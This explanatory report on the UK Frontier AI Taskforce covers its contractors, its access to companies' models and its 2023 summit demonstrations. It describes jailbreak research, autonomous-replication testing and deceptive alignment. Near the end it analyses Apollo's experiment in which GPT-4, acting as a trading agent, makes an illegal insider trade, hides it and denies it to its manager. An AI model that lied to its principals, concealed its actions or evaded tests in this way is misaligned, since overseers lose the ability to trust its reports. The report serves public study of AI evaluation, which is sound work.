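| Collective Intelligence Project | 7 September | Two co-founders on secondment |
| Center for AI Safety | 7 September | Help in reaching other scientists |
| Redwood Research | 7 September | Unclear |
| RAND | 7 September | Unclear |
| Advai | October | Paid contract |
| Faculty | October | Paid contract |
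| Gryphon Scientific | October | Paid contract |
| Apollo Research | 30 October | Joint research, already under way |
| OpenMined | 30 October | Joint work on software |

These forms can overlap, since a government can also pay for joint research. The Taskforce did not mention paying any of the seven partners that have no known contract in its two progress reports, but it may still have paid some of them.

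The total of eleven is slightly generous because it includes Redwood Research and RAND. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce announced four partnerships and said it would also be "engaging with" the teams at these two organisations, a much weaker commitment. By 30 October it listed both among the partnerships it had already announced. It may have reached firmer agreements with them in between, but it did not describe any.

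### The paid contracts

DSIT published notices for four contracts, and these notices help check the Taskforce's announcements. The largest contract was with Faculty, for £487,325 before VAT, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023). The second largest was with Trail of Bits, for £406,100, according to DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023). Contracts Finder (2023), the government's website for public contracts, also lists all four, with their start and end dates.

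| Partner | Dates in 2023 | Value | Approximate cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 5 September to 3 November | £487,325 | £57,000 |
| Trail of Bits | 18 September to 30 October | £406,100 | £67,000 |
| Advai | 25 September to 20 November | £122,870 | £15,000 |
| Gryphon Scientific | 21 September to 20 November | £52,776 | £6,000 |

Together the four cost about £1.07 million, or roughly 1% of the Taskforce's £100 million.

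The Taskforce announced some partnerships well after the work had begun. Faculty's contract started two days before the first progress report, which did not mention the company. The Taskforce named Faculty, along with Advai and Gryphon, in the October update, which Dean (2023) reproduces in *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks*.

In that update, the government promised that the new partners' findings would inform presentations and discussions at the summit. But Faculty's contract ran until the day after the summit closed, and Advai and Gryphon had more than two weeks of work left at that point, so those two could have offered only interim results.

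DSIT awarded all four contracts without inviting other organisations to compete. For Faculty and Trail of Bits, it explained that only the chosen firm could supply the services "owing to technical reasons". Procurement law allowed a direct award on those grounds if the buyer had no reasonable alternative. DSIT wrote that each firm had a "unique capability" but did not say what the capability was, so a rival firm could not have judged whether it had it too. DSIT also listed price as the criterion for choosing between bids, although there was only one bid for each contract.

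The direct award to Faculty deserved more explanation than the others because Hogarth had owned shares in the company and may still have owned them on 5 September.

### Cyber attacks and weak safeguards

Trail of Bits is an American cybersecurity firm that does research and advises organisations that face determined attackers. The Taskforce wanted "a deep collaboration" with it on how frontier AI might affect cybersecurity. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in checking safety-critical software, was to lead the work. Khlaaf had led OpenAI's safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code.

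The contract covered two related tasks. Its description is about developing "structured foundation evaluations around cyber capabilities", and its title is about how the worldwide spread of such capabilities would affect national security. A structured evaluation is a fixed set of tasks with agreed scoring, which testers can repeat on the next model to see what has changed. For example, they might give a model 20 programs with known security flaws and count how many flaws it finds. The effect on national security also depends on who would use the model and how well Britain's computer systems would resist them, so test scores alone cannot determine it.

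DSIT's *Framework Award Form* required Trail of Bits to deliver this assessment of national security. The form was signed on behalf of "DSIT (Frontier AI Taskforce)" on 14 September, four days before the work began. It describes the work as "Phase 1B, Month 2-3", which implies an earlier month of work, perhaps under a separate agreement. If so, the £406,100 was not the whole cost. DSIT removed the detailed prices from the published form, so the firm's daily rates are unknown.

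According to Contracts Finder, the contract ended two days before the summit, though DSIT could extend it by up to four weeks. The entry still lists the buyer as the "AI Foundation Model Taskforce" and its purpose as the safe use of foundation models across the economy. DSIT published that description on 6 October, four weeks after the Taskforce changed its name and narrowed its mission.

Advai was looking for ways to attack AI itself, whereas Trail of Bits was studying how people might use AI to attack computer systems. For instance, a user may be able to word a request so that a model ignores its training and gives dangerous instructions. Advai is a British company that had "grown out of UK Ministry of Defence contracts" (Carruthers, 2023, *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce*). On Contracts Finder, DSIT describes the job only as research into AI safety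 "regarding a unique capability Advai have".

DSIT does not appear to have published a report from either firm. Withholding some of this work is reasonable, because a list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. DSIT could still have published a short account of the methods and the number of models tested.

### Biology and help for novices

Gryphon Scientific was an American consultancy with experience in public health and biodefence (protection against biological attacks and dangerous outbreaks). It had worked for the US government and countries in the Middle East and North Africa. According to Contracts Finder, its task was to find out how much large language models could speed up life sciences research.

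Opportunities and risks are hard to separate in biology, even in a study like this one, which sounds more concerned with opportunities. A model that helps a laboratory work out why an experiment failed could speed up the development of a vaccine, and similar help could enable someone to grow a dangerous virus. Gryphon's background in biodefence suggests that the Taskforce was interested in both the opportunities and the risks.

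Gryphon received only about 5% of the money in the four known contracts, although the Taskforce had named biology as one of its two main concerns. Trail of Bits received nearly eight times as much for work on the other, cybersecurity. The government already employed experts in biological weapons, who may have done part of the biology work, and Faculty's project may have covered some of it too.

Faculty is a British company that builds AI systems for other organisations and had worked with the government for nearly a decade. It had helped the NHS build an early warning system for COVID-19 and the Home Office detect Islamic State propaganda online. The Taskforce asked Faculty how far large language models could "uplift a novice bad actor's capability", and how future models might increase the risk.

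Uplift is the difference a model makes to what someone can do. Many dangerous facts are already in libraries and on the internet, so showing that a chatbot will repeat them does not establish uplift. Researchers usually measure it by giving two groups of beginners the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. One group has only the internet, and the other has the internet and a model. If 10 out of 100 people succeed in the first group and 16 out of 100 in the second, the uplift is six percentage points. Such studies are hard to run because they need many volunteers and a task that is realistic but harmless.

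Neither the Taskforce nor DSIT described Faculty's method, and DSIT does not appear to have published Faculty's or Gryphon's results. Eight or nine weeks was enough time for little more than a small experiment of this kind.

### Loss of human control

ARC Evals, which later became METR, was the testing arm of a non-profit that Paul Christiano, an adviser to the Taskforce, had co-founded. Before working with the Taskforce, it had tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic for "autonomous replication and adaptation".

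Autonomous replication involves several abilities that would be dangerous together. The model would have to copy itself to a new computer, get money or computing power to keep running, and get around obstacles such as a blocked account. If it could do all this without help, its developer might not be able to shut it down. Testers can break the problem into smaller tasks, such as renting a server or persuading a person to help, and record how far the model gets with each. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the early versions that the team tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

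The Taskforce wanted this experience because hardly anyone else had it. ARC Evals had already designed such tests, run them on unreleased models and dealt with the companies that owned the models, all of which the Taskforce hoped to do itself. ARC Evals' new task was to assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit, meaning dangers that existing models did not yet pose but their successors might. This was urgent because the Taskforce expected a few companies to finish training considerably more capable models in the first half of 2024.

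The Taskforce placed RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, in the same area of work. It said that two RAND researchers, Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton, would help with "driving forward this agenda", but did not give them a more specific task. Redwood Research was also a partner.

Apollo Research also studied loss of control by examining how language models behave and what happens inside them. It was particularly interested in "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training or testing because that serves some other aim, then behaves differently once it has the chance. This is a problem for every other evaluator, because a model that recognised a test could hide a dangerous ability.

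The Taskforce wrote on 30 October that it had already been working with Apollo, so the partnership began before it was announced. The partnership led to the clearest public result of the eleven, an experiment on deception that Apollo showed at the summit. ARC Evals' work for the Taskforce does not seem to have led to a comparable public result.

### Effects on society, software and other scientists

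The Collective Intelligence Project is a non-profit that develops new ways for people to govern powerful technologies. Its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined the Taskforce on secondment to develop "social evaluations", or tests of how a model might affect people and institutions. Such a test might check whether a model gives worse careers advice to people from some backgrounds, or how easily it changes people's political opinions.

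This was the only part of the September announcement addressing everyday harms, and it partly answered Baroness Harding's complaint that the Taskforce had focused too narrowly on security. It was also the only partnership that definitely brought outsiders into the team. In October the Taskforce cited the project's research on letting members of the public choose the rules for an AI model, but did not claim to have commissioned it.

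The Taskforce planned to "develop and deploy" infrastructure with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes openly available software, for research involving several governments and organisations. OpenMined specialises in managing access to data, computing power and models. If a company were willing to let officials test a model but not to give them a copy, software could let the officials send in a test, let the company approve it, and return only the results. The Taskforce announced this plan three days before it became an institute, so most of the work must have come later.

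The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that researches large-scale risks from AI and helps others study them, had the vaguest task. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues were to help the Taskforce "interface with and enable the broader scientific community" before the summit. In practice this probably meant introductions and advice, which are useful to a new organisation but leave outsiders little to assess.

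### The argument over outside evaluators

The best argument for using outside organisations was that the Taskforce had little time. In September it had ten expert researchers and seven weeks until the summit. The money for its contract with Trail of Bits would have paid four researchers £100,000 each for a year, but the Taskforce could not have found, vetted and hired four cybersecurity experts in time for them to produce anything by November.

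The civil service could not match AI companies' salaries, but under a contract DSIT could pay a firm's commercial fees and leave the firm to pay its staff. Jean Innes, who had worked in a government department before joining the Alan Turing Institute, told the Communications and Digital Committee that it was hard to find people inside government who understood such issues, particularly at speed. Some expertise would not have justified a permanent post either. For example, the Taskforce might need a biodefence consultant for two months and then not again until the next group of models.

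The strongest objection is that some partners had ties to AI companies. In its first progress report, the Taskforce argued that "a neutral third party" should develop evaluations, so that companies did not assess their own models. But ARC Evals had worked with two of those companies, and Khlaaf had worked for one of them. The Collective Intelligence Project had done its research on public rules for AI with Anthropic.

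This can matter even if nobody behaved badly. An evaluator that wants to see a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and may be a little slower to publish an embarrassing result. It may also keep looking for the dangers that it and the company already agree are important. But people would have struggled to learn to test unreleased models without working with the companies that made them. The Taskforce was open about ARC Evals' and Khlaaf's earlier work, and rightly presented it as a qualification. It would have been sensible for government researchers to repeat some of the partners' tests as a precaution, but it is not clear that they did.

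The field was also small, though perhaps not as small as DSIT suggested. In early 2024 DSIT again gave its "only supplier" explanation for several contracts on behalf of the new AI Safety Institute. DSIT (2024) gives this reason for buying £235,084 of biological tests from FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* gives the same reason for paying Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, £155,012 to write tasks for testing AI systems. It is hard to believe that only one organisation could write such tasks.

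The institute also hired a second firm for cyber evaluations, Pattern Labs, in February 2024. The contract's value rose by half, from £195,434 to £293,151, when DSIT extended the work (Contracts Finder, 2024). Pattern Labs may therefore have been an alternative to Trail of Bits in September 2023, although the two jobs may have required different skills and Pattern Labs may not have been ready by then.

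None of the eleven partners was a university or the Alan Turing Institute. Neil Lawrence told the Lords committee that Britain had world-leading experts on language models, and mentioned the University of Edinburgh's "outstanding groups". The Taskforce recruited individual academics from Oxford and Cambridge, but it chose its partners largely from the small group of organisations that already worked on AI risk. It might have heard from a wider range of researchers if it had let others bid.

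Outside experts can also take their knowledge with them when their contracts end. Hogarth had described the Taskforce's core objective as state capacity, and a consultant's report adds little to that capacity unless officials learn to do the next test themselves. Trail of Bits and Gryphon were based in New York and Maryland, so their knowledge also stayed abroad. This was odd for a body that ministers had founded to build sovereign capability, even if the United States is a close ally.

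The institute soon hired three of the four contractors again. Faculty received £1,054,475 for three months' work from January 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2024). Its work covered models that handle images as well as text, a system for getting round models' safeguards, and spear-phishing, which is fraud using messages tailored to the victim. DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024) records £255,600 for Trail of Bits. According to Contracts Finder (2024), Gryphon's new contract was worth £392,487, more than seven times as much as its first.

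These three contracts totalled about £1.7 million, nearly 60% more than the four original contracts combined. The institute presumably paid for more work because it thought the earlier work was good. It also still needed the same firms two months after the Taskforce had reported that its own research team had 150 years of combined experience.

Since then the government has built up much more expertise of its own while still using outside help. The institute, usually called AISI, now has more than 100 technical staff. According to Contracts Finder (2025), it awarded a £2.3 million contract in October 2024 to run a fund for external evaluations, because it wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it could use. Find a Tender, another government contracts website, lists a further £5 million for research and evaluations in July 2025.

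Buying tests is safer for an organisation with 100 specialists than for one with ten, because a larger staff can check the tests and adapt them for the next model. The evaluators still depend on the companies' cooperation. Staff from METR and Faculty now belong to a group at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, that is working out how outsiders can examine frontier models securely. The group also includes someone from Google DeepMind, according to RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*.

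## Access to the companies' models

The Taskforce's researchers and partners could test an unreleased model only with its developer's permission. Three leading companies promised access in June 2023. Over the next five months, ministers and the Taskforce described that promise in increasingly strong terms while officials were still negotiating the details.

### Degrees of access

A tester may get access to a model before its public release or only afterwards. That access may be limited to sending the model questions, or it may also let the tester train the model further or study its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's help.

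| Kind of access | What the tester can do | What the tester can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Send questions to a released model, like any customer | Whether it gives biased or dangerous answers, and whether users can talk it out of its safeguards |
| Use before release | Send the same questions earlier | The same things, while the company can still fix or delay the model |
| Further training (fine-tuning) | Adjust the model with new examples | What a determined attacker could turn the model into |
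| Inspection of inner workings | Study the weights and the model's internal activity | Possibly why it gives an answer, and whether it acts differently when it recognises a test |

Suppose a model refuses all of 100 requests for help with making a toxin. A tester who can only ask questions may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but refuses to answer. If the tester trains the model further on examples of helpful answers and it then gives correct instructions for 60 of the requests, it probably had the knowledge before the further training.

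Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023 that, under the government's rule of thumb, officials needed access to a model "in whatever mode it will be made available to the public". If a company was going to release a model as a chatbot, officials should test it as a chatbot. If customers could fine-tune the model, officials should be able to as well, and if the company was going to publish the whole model, they needed the whole model. Clifford called this a minimum and thought many companies would say it did not go far enough.

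Under the rule, a company has to show officials no more than it will soon show its customers, which makes the rule easier to accept. But after the test, the company can change what customers may do. Two days before the hearing, OpenAI had announced that it was making fine-tuning easier, so a test of its chatbot alone could soon have been out of date. The rule also does not cover what a thief could do with stolen weights.

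Stephen Metcalfe MP asked whether a model might learn from the government's test questions. Clifford replied that ChatGPT did not learn from one session to the next, and that officials had "logging-free access", under which companies would not use the testers' questions in any future version. Officials have another reason to want this, because detailed questions about a weapon would show what the government knew and what worried it.

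### From "early or priority" to "deeper" access

On 12 June Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". "Early" presumably meant before public release, but "priority" could mean much less, such as getting access ahead of other customers to a model already on sale. Because of the "or", a company could arguably keep this promise without showing officials an unreleased model. Sunak did not say how deep the access would be. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

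The UK government repeated the promise in nearly the same words when it appointed Hogarth on 18 June. This time it said the promise had been made to the Taskforce, and it did not name the companies.

On 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had "already committed to giving us deep model access", so that its researchers were "not constrained" in their work on evaluations. It cited Sunak's announcement, but he had not promised deep access. The companies may have offered more in private over the summer. The Taskforce also mentioned computing power for fine-tuning and for research on models' inner workings, but its researchers could have done both on openly available models without any company's permission.

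On 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that "several large AI companies" had committed in June to "early and deeper access", and that it had been working with them since then "to secure this world first model access". A reader of the September report would reasonably have thought that the researchers already had the access they needed. The two accounts are consistent, though, because a company can commit to access before providing it.

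### The summit agreement

Three days later, at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models".

Nine companies took part. Clifford told MPs that seven of them had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The British government added Mistral AI, a French company that favours open models, and Elon Musk's xAI.

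The published text is much weaker than Sunak's description. In the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. They agreed that models should be tested before and after release, but no company committed to giving a particular government access to a particular model, and the statement set no date or level of access. The next day, Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear which models governments would test, or when.

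In the statement, governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries", and agreed to work with other governments "as appropriate". The wording about where models were developed mattered a good deal later, because most of the nine companies were American, which gave the United States a better claim than Britain to test their models. However, the statement preserved the responsibilities of countries where people only use a model.

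Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies had agreed in this statement to provide access for pre-deployment testing, though its text does not go that far. He acknowledged that the agreement was non-binding and made in good faith, and that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow".

The government was also working on separate access agreements with the three companies from June. In the hearing, Clifford referred both to "the agreements that we have" and to agreements "being negotiated". Perhaps the Taskforce had some working terms while lawyers negotiated the rest. He called the documents hugely complex because of commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published one, so outsiders cannot check how long the testers would have with a model or who could decide to publish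 the results.

### Why the promise was voluntary

Ministers did not want to wait for legal powers. In December, Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a new law takes about a year on average, while the next models would come out within six months. She also thought a rushed law could stifle innovation. The argument about timing was a good reason to start with a voluntary arrangement in 2023, but not to keep one indefinitely.

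The companies had reasons to hesitate. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI had declined to publish details of GPT-4 and the computing power behind it, citing competition and safety. Officials who saw the next model would learn things that a rival or an investor would pay to know. Every extra copy of the weights would also increase the risk of theft.

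Testing could also delay a model's release. According to Clifford, OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, at a time when OpenAI had no serious competitor in chatbots. By late 2023 it had several, and each extra month of testing would mean another month without customers for a new model.

In return, a company could draw on the security services' knowledge of cyber and biological threats. An official test might also reassure business customers, although the test had limited value as advertising because the government refused to certify any model as safe. Cooperation may have helped the companies politically too. Donelan cited their voluntary agreement as evidence of good intentions at the same hearing where she ruled out an AI bill for that session of Parliament. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, was more sceptical and asked whether she was aware of the risk that leading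 companies would use public policy to block smaller rivals.

The voluntary route was quick for the government and encouraged companies to explain how their models worked, which a legal order might not have done. But it gave officials the same reason that outside evaluators had to stay on good terms with the companies. GovAI also favoured a voluntary pilot scheme, because the heads of the leading companies had said they were willing to share sensitive details with policymakers.

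### What the companies delivered

There is good evidence that the Taskforce tested existing models, but none that it tested an unreleased one. On 13 December, Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that its researchers had evaluated "some of the previous models", which had made the summit demonstrations possible. She said they had not evaluated the next generation because it was not ready.

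The Taskforce also did not get the deepest kind of access from the three companies. Clifford said it had not asked for full model weights "at this stage" because it did not need them for the tests he had described. It is unclear whether any company let the Taskforce fine-tune its models. The Taskforce's clearest advantage over an ordinary customer was the promise not to use the testers' questions. This access was more limited than "deep model access" suggests, though the Taskforce had little time.

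The first report of testing before release came three months after the summit, when Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute: third progress report* that the new institute had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies". He did not name the companies. That spring, the institute mentioned only "a frontier model" that it had tested before release, and reported "real engagement" from the leading companies.

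A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which had been a Taskforce partner, relayed Politico's reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the institute before release. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public.

If Politico was right, the three companies had not done what Sunak announced at Bletchley, but it is much harder to show that they broke the published statement, which did not require them to hand anything over. OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that "priority" access to released models satisfied the June promise, which Meta had never made. Meta's case was arguably the most serious for safety, because it released its models openly and could not recall them.

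Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Commons science committee called on the next government to identify any developers that had refused access, contrary to the summit agreement. Naming them was about the only penalty available. Ministers instead kept the details private. Camrose told peers in May 2024 that the institute would publish its findings where appropriate, subject to commercial secrecy and national security. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, writing that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters. Secrecy may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it also prevents Parliament from finding out which of them do.

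### Access in 2026

In November 2024, a minister in the Labour government that had taken office that July told the Lords that the few companies developing the most advanced models would face binding requirements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) says that in January 2025 ministers were about to publish a consultation on such rules. Nearly two years later, a Commons committee still listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten critical gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety.

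Voluntary access later improved considerably. Narayan wrote in October 2025 that the successor body tested models before and after release, so its total of more than 30 presumably includes some that were already public. In April 2026 the body was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

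Access does not give testers the power to stop a release. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti said to Narayan that Britain had no system of prior approval for AI like the one for medicines (the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)). Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet, and that testing before release, with enforcement afterwards, was an appropriate starting position. In May, the MP Anneliese Dodds objected that such testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief.

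The weakness of a voluntary arrangement became obvious that September, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, relays this from Politico and adds that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies". This was close to the Bletchley statement, under which each government was to ensure that models developed in its own country were tested.

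*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) considers the institute highly effective but warns that its way of working depends on the companies' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) likewise concluded that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". Voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that a company will act when it disagrees with the institute's assessment.

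Ministers have sent mixed signals about whether to make testing compulsory. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October they proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But in December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing, according to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026). He argued that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

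That is a real risk, since companies could release their models later in Britain or not at all. A British law could keep an untested model off the British market, but it could hardly make an American company hand one over if the White House objected. A company that refused would still lose its British customers, whereas under the voluntary arrangement it risks little more than bad publicity if its refusal becomes known.

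## Evaluations and the demonstrations at the AI Safety Summit

A tester with access to a model still has to turn a general worry into something measurable. The Taskforce's researchers did this in 2023 with a test of careers advice, which AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes in some detail. It had four steps:

1. The researchers began with a feared harm: a chatbot that people treat as a friend might steer teenagers from poorer families away from well-paid careers.
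2. They turned this into a task. They wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, varied the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs, and asked a model to recommend a career.
3. They measured how often it recommended each career. A teenager who liked French and history got "diplomat" 93% of the time with affluent parents, but only 13% of the time with less affluent ones. "Historian" rose from 4% to 74%.
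4. They judged that the advice was biased.

A number alone is not enough for the last step. Someone could argue that the model was being realistic, because a diplomatic career is easier for people with money and connections, but such advice would also help keep it that way. The published figures cover only one teenager, so it is hard to tell whether the gap was typical.

Testing for other harms requires different methods. Exam-style questions are a quick way to find out roughly what a model knows. Red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave harmfully, goes deeper but takes longer. Testers can also measure how much a model helps a beginner, or give it tools and see whether it can finish a long task alone. By spring 2024, AISI (2024) was recording whether a model complied with harmful requests, answered correctly and completed its tasks. These measures work best together, since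 a model that complies with every dangerous request but answers incorrectly gives a criminal little help.

A demonstration needs only one success. If a model gives working instructions for a cyber attack once in 1,000 attempts, a demonstrator can show that one attempt, which is good evidence that the model can do it. An evaluator would report the 0.1% success rate and explain how they chose the 1,000 attempts. Neither result shows how often people would ask for such instructions in practice, or how much damage the instructions would do.

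### The ten-minute demonstrations

The Taskforce's research programme for the summit consisted of short projects. Partners did some alone and others with the Taskforce, and government researchers did the rest. On 30 October the Taskforce wrote that it would show the first results on the opening day, in ten-minute demonstrations covering four areas of risk. It expected these to be "the most compelling and nuanced presentations of frontier AI risks" by any government so far, and hoped they would raise awareness.

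Hogarth later gave a slightly different aim, to "ground the discussion in the evidence". The two aims conflict a little, because the most compelling ten minutes will probably leave out the attempts in which nothing happened. AISI wrote in February 2024 that the purpose "was not to present robust evaluations research" but to show a broad audience what current models could do and what the next ones might.

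| Area | What AISI later described | Who did the research |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Projects from before the summit on cyber attacks, safeguards and biology, but not the demonstration itself | The Taskforce, Trail of Bits and Faculty |
| Harm to society | Bias in careers advice and in AI-generated images | The Taskforce |
| Loss of human control | A phishing agent, a trading agent and a test of one model checking another | METR (formerly ARC Evals), Apollo Research and Redwood Research |
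| Unpredictable progress | Only that there was a session on it | Unclear |

Gryphon Scientific, which had a contract to study biology, does not appear in AISI's account. METR showed some unpublished work at the summit. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare their models for the tests.

According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, Taskforce staff presented the trading agent, but Apollo did the research. Neither the BBC nor AISI names the presenters.

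Delegates then discussed the same four areas in separate roundtables, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises. The group on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people. The group on loss of control thought that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting and generally failed at long plans. Both groups were more worried about future models. The demonstrations may have influenced the groups, but the summaries do not mention the demonstrations.

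### Apollo's trading agent

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, describes the best documented of the demonstrations. The researchers told GPT-4 to manage a share portfolio for a fictional company. It could consult an analysis tool, send messages to colleagues and trade, and it had to explain each trade to its manager. It also had a notepad for its reasoning, which it was supposed to treat as private. No real money or shares were involved.

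The researchers then put the agent under pressure. It received a message that the company was in trouble and needed better results, and its own earlier attempts at trading had gone badly. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The agent had information that trading on such a tip was illegal, and nobody told it to make the trade or lie about it.

*GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, gives the main results from 300 runs. GPT-4 bought the shares in about 75% of them. In about 78% of those cases, it did not tell its manager that the tip had played a part. When the researchers followed up on these deceptive reports and asked whether it had known about the merger, GPT-4 denied knowing about 88% of the time.

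Each percentage is a share of the one before. Out of 300 runs, about 225 would have included the illegal trade, 176 a misleading report and 154 a direct denial as well. GPT-4 therefore went all the way from the trade to the denial in roughly half the runs. (AISI gives 70% for the trade instead of 75%, possibly from an earlier set of runs.)

The researchers also changed the prompt to see what was causing the behaviour. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

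| Version of the scenario | Runs with the illegal trade | Share of those trades that it concealed | Concealed trades as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 78% | 59% |
| Prompt discouraged illegal trades | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| No message about the company's poor performance | 10% | 61% | 6% |
| No message and no failed trades | 0% | None to conceal | 0% |

The warning prevented most of the trades, so the share of runs with a concealed trade fell from 59% to 8%. GPT-4 concealed 95% of the trades it still made, but this does not necessarily mean the warning made it more dishonest. It may have concealed so many because an agent that trades despite a warning has more to hide.

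The zero in the last row is less certain. Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure* reported that no version of the scenario reduced insider trading or deception to 0%. The two articles may have used different versions of the paper. Either way, the pressure had a large effect, since removing one message cut the rate of illegal trades from 75% to 10%.

### What the experiment shows

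Apollo's researchers had studied a single example, so in the paper they treated it as "an existence proof" and drew no conclusions about how likely such behaviour was in practice. Hobbhahn told the BBC that the scenario had been hard to find, which he called "a little bit soothing". He also said that the model's deception was "not consistent or strategic in any sense" and was "more of an accident".

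This is rather different from the paper's title. There, "strategically" presumably means only that the lie served a purpose within one conversation. GPT-4 wrote in the notepad that it "must mention only the public market data" to its manager, which is some evidence for this reading. Hobbhahn seems to have been denying the broader claim that the model was plotting against its users in general. A delegate who saw ten minutes of the experiment could easily have missed the distinction. Apollo's own video described "a real AI model deceiving its users, on its own".

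Some of the critics work for AISI, the body that the Taskforce became. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), all at AISI, compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers had been impressed by striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but they did not check how often such combinations came up by chance or whether the trainers were prompting them. Summerfield and his colleagues thought that studies of scheming were making similar mistakes, and gave the trading agent as one example.

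They had several objections:

- Many studies had no proper comparison between conditions.
- Researchers wrote elaborate stories that seemed designed to produce bad behaviour, so the results revealed little about what a model would do elsewhere.
- A model that plays a ruthless trader may just be following the prompt, as an actor can play a gangster without being one.
- Other people quoted the findings without the authors' caveats.

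The first objection does not fit the trading agent very well, because Apollo did compare versions with more and less pressure. The second is much stronger, because Apollo found a combination of pressures that produced deception, but nobody knows how often a real trading agent would meet it.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, developed the third objection by imagining a machine that tosses one coin to determine whether it trades on inside information and another to determine whether it admits this. A quarter of the time it will trade and not admit it, although nothing in the machine is trying to mislead anyone. To show that a model lies because lying is useful, Shkolnikov suggested comparing how often it denies trades it made with how often it confesses to trades it did not make. If it often makes false denials but rarely makes false confessions, the advantage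 of lying is probably part of the reason. Apollo measured deception only in runs where the model had made the trade.

Shkolnikov also pointed out that language models choose their words partly at random, so a single misleading answer may not be the one the model was most likely to give. That matters less when the misleading answer comes up 78% or 88% of the time. But even consistent lying would not show that the model had developed a deceptive aim of its own, since Apollo had supplied the role, the goal and the pressure.

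A bank that used this agent would have a serious legal problem wherever the deception came from, and Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour can be harmful. The objections matter more to Apollo's main interest, which was whether models have hidden aims, because the experiment is much weaker evidence of that. Fortune (2023) reported that Apollo wanted to develop evaluations that could detect deception, so that nobody would release a model able to cheat its safety tests. The trading experiment was not such an evaluation, though it gave a reason to build them.

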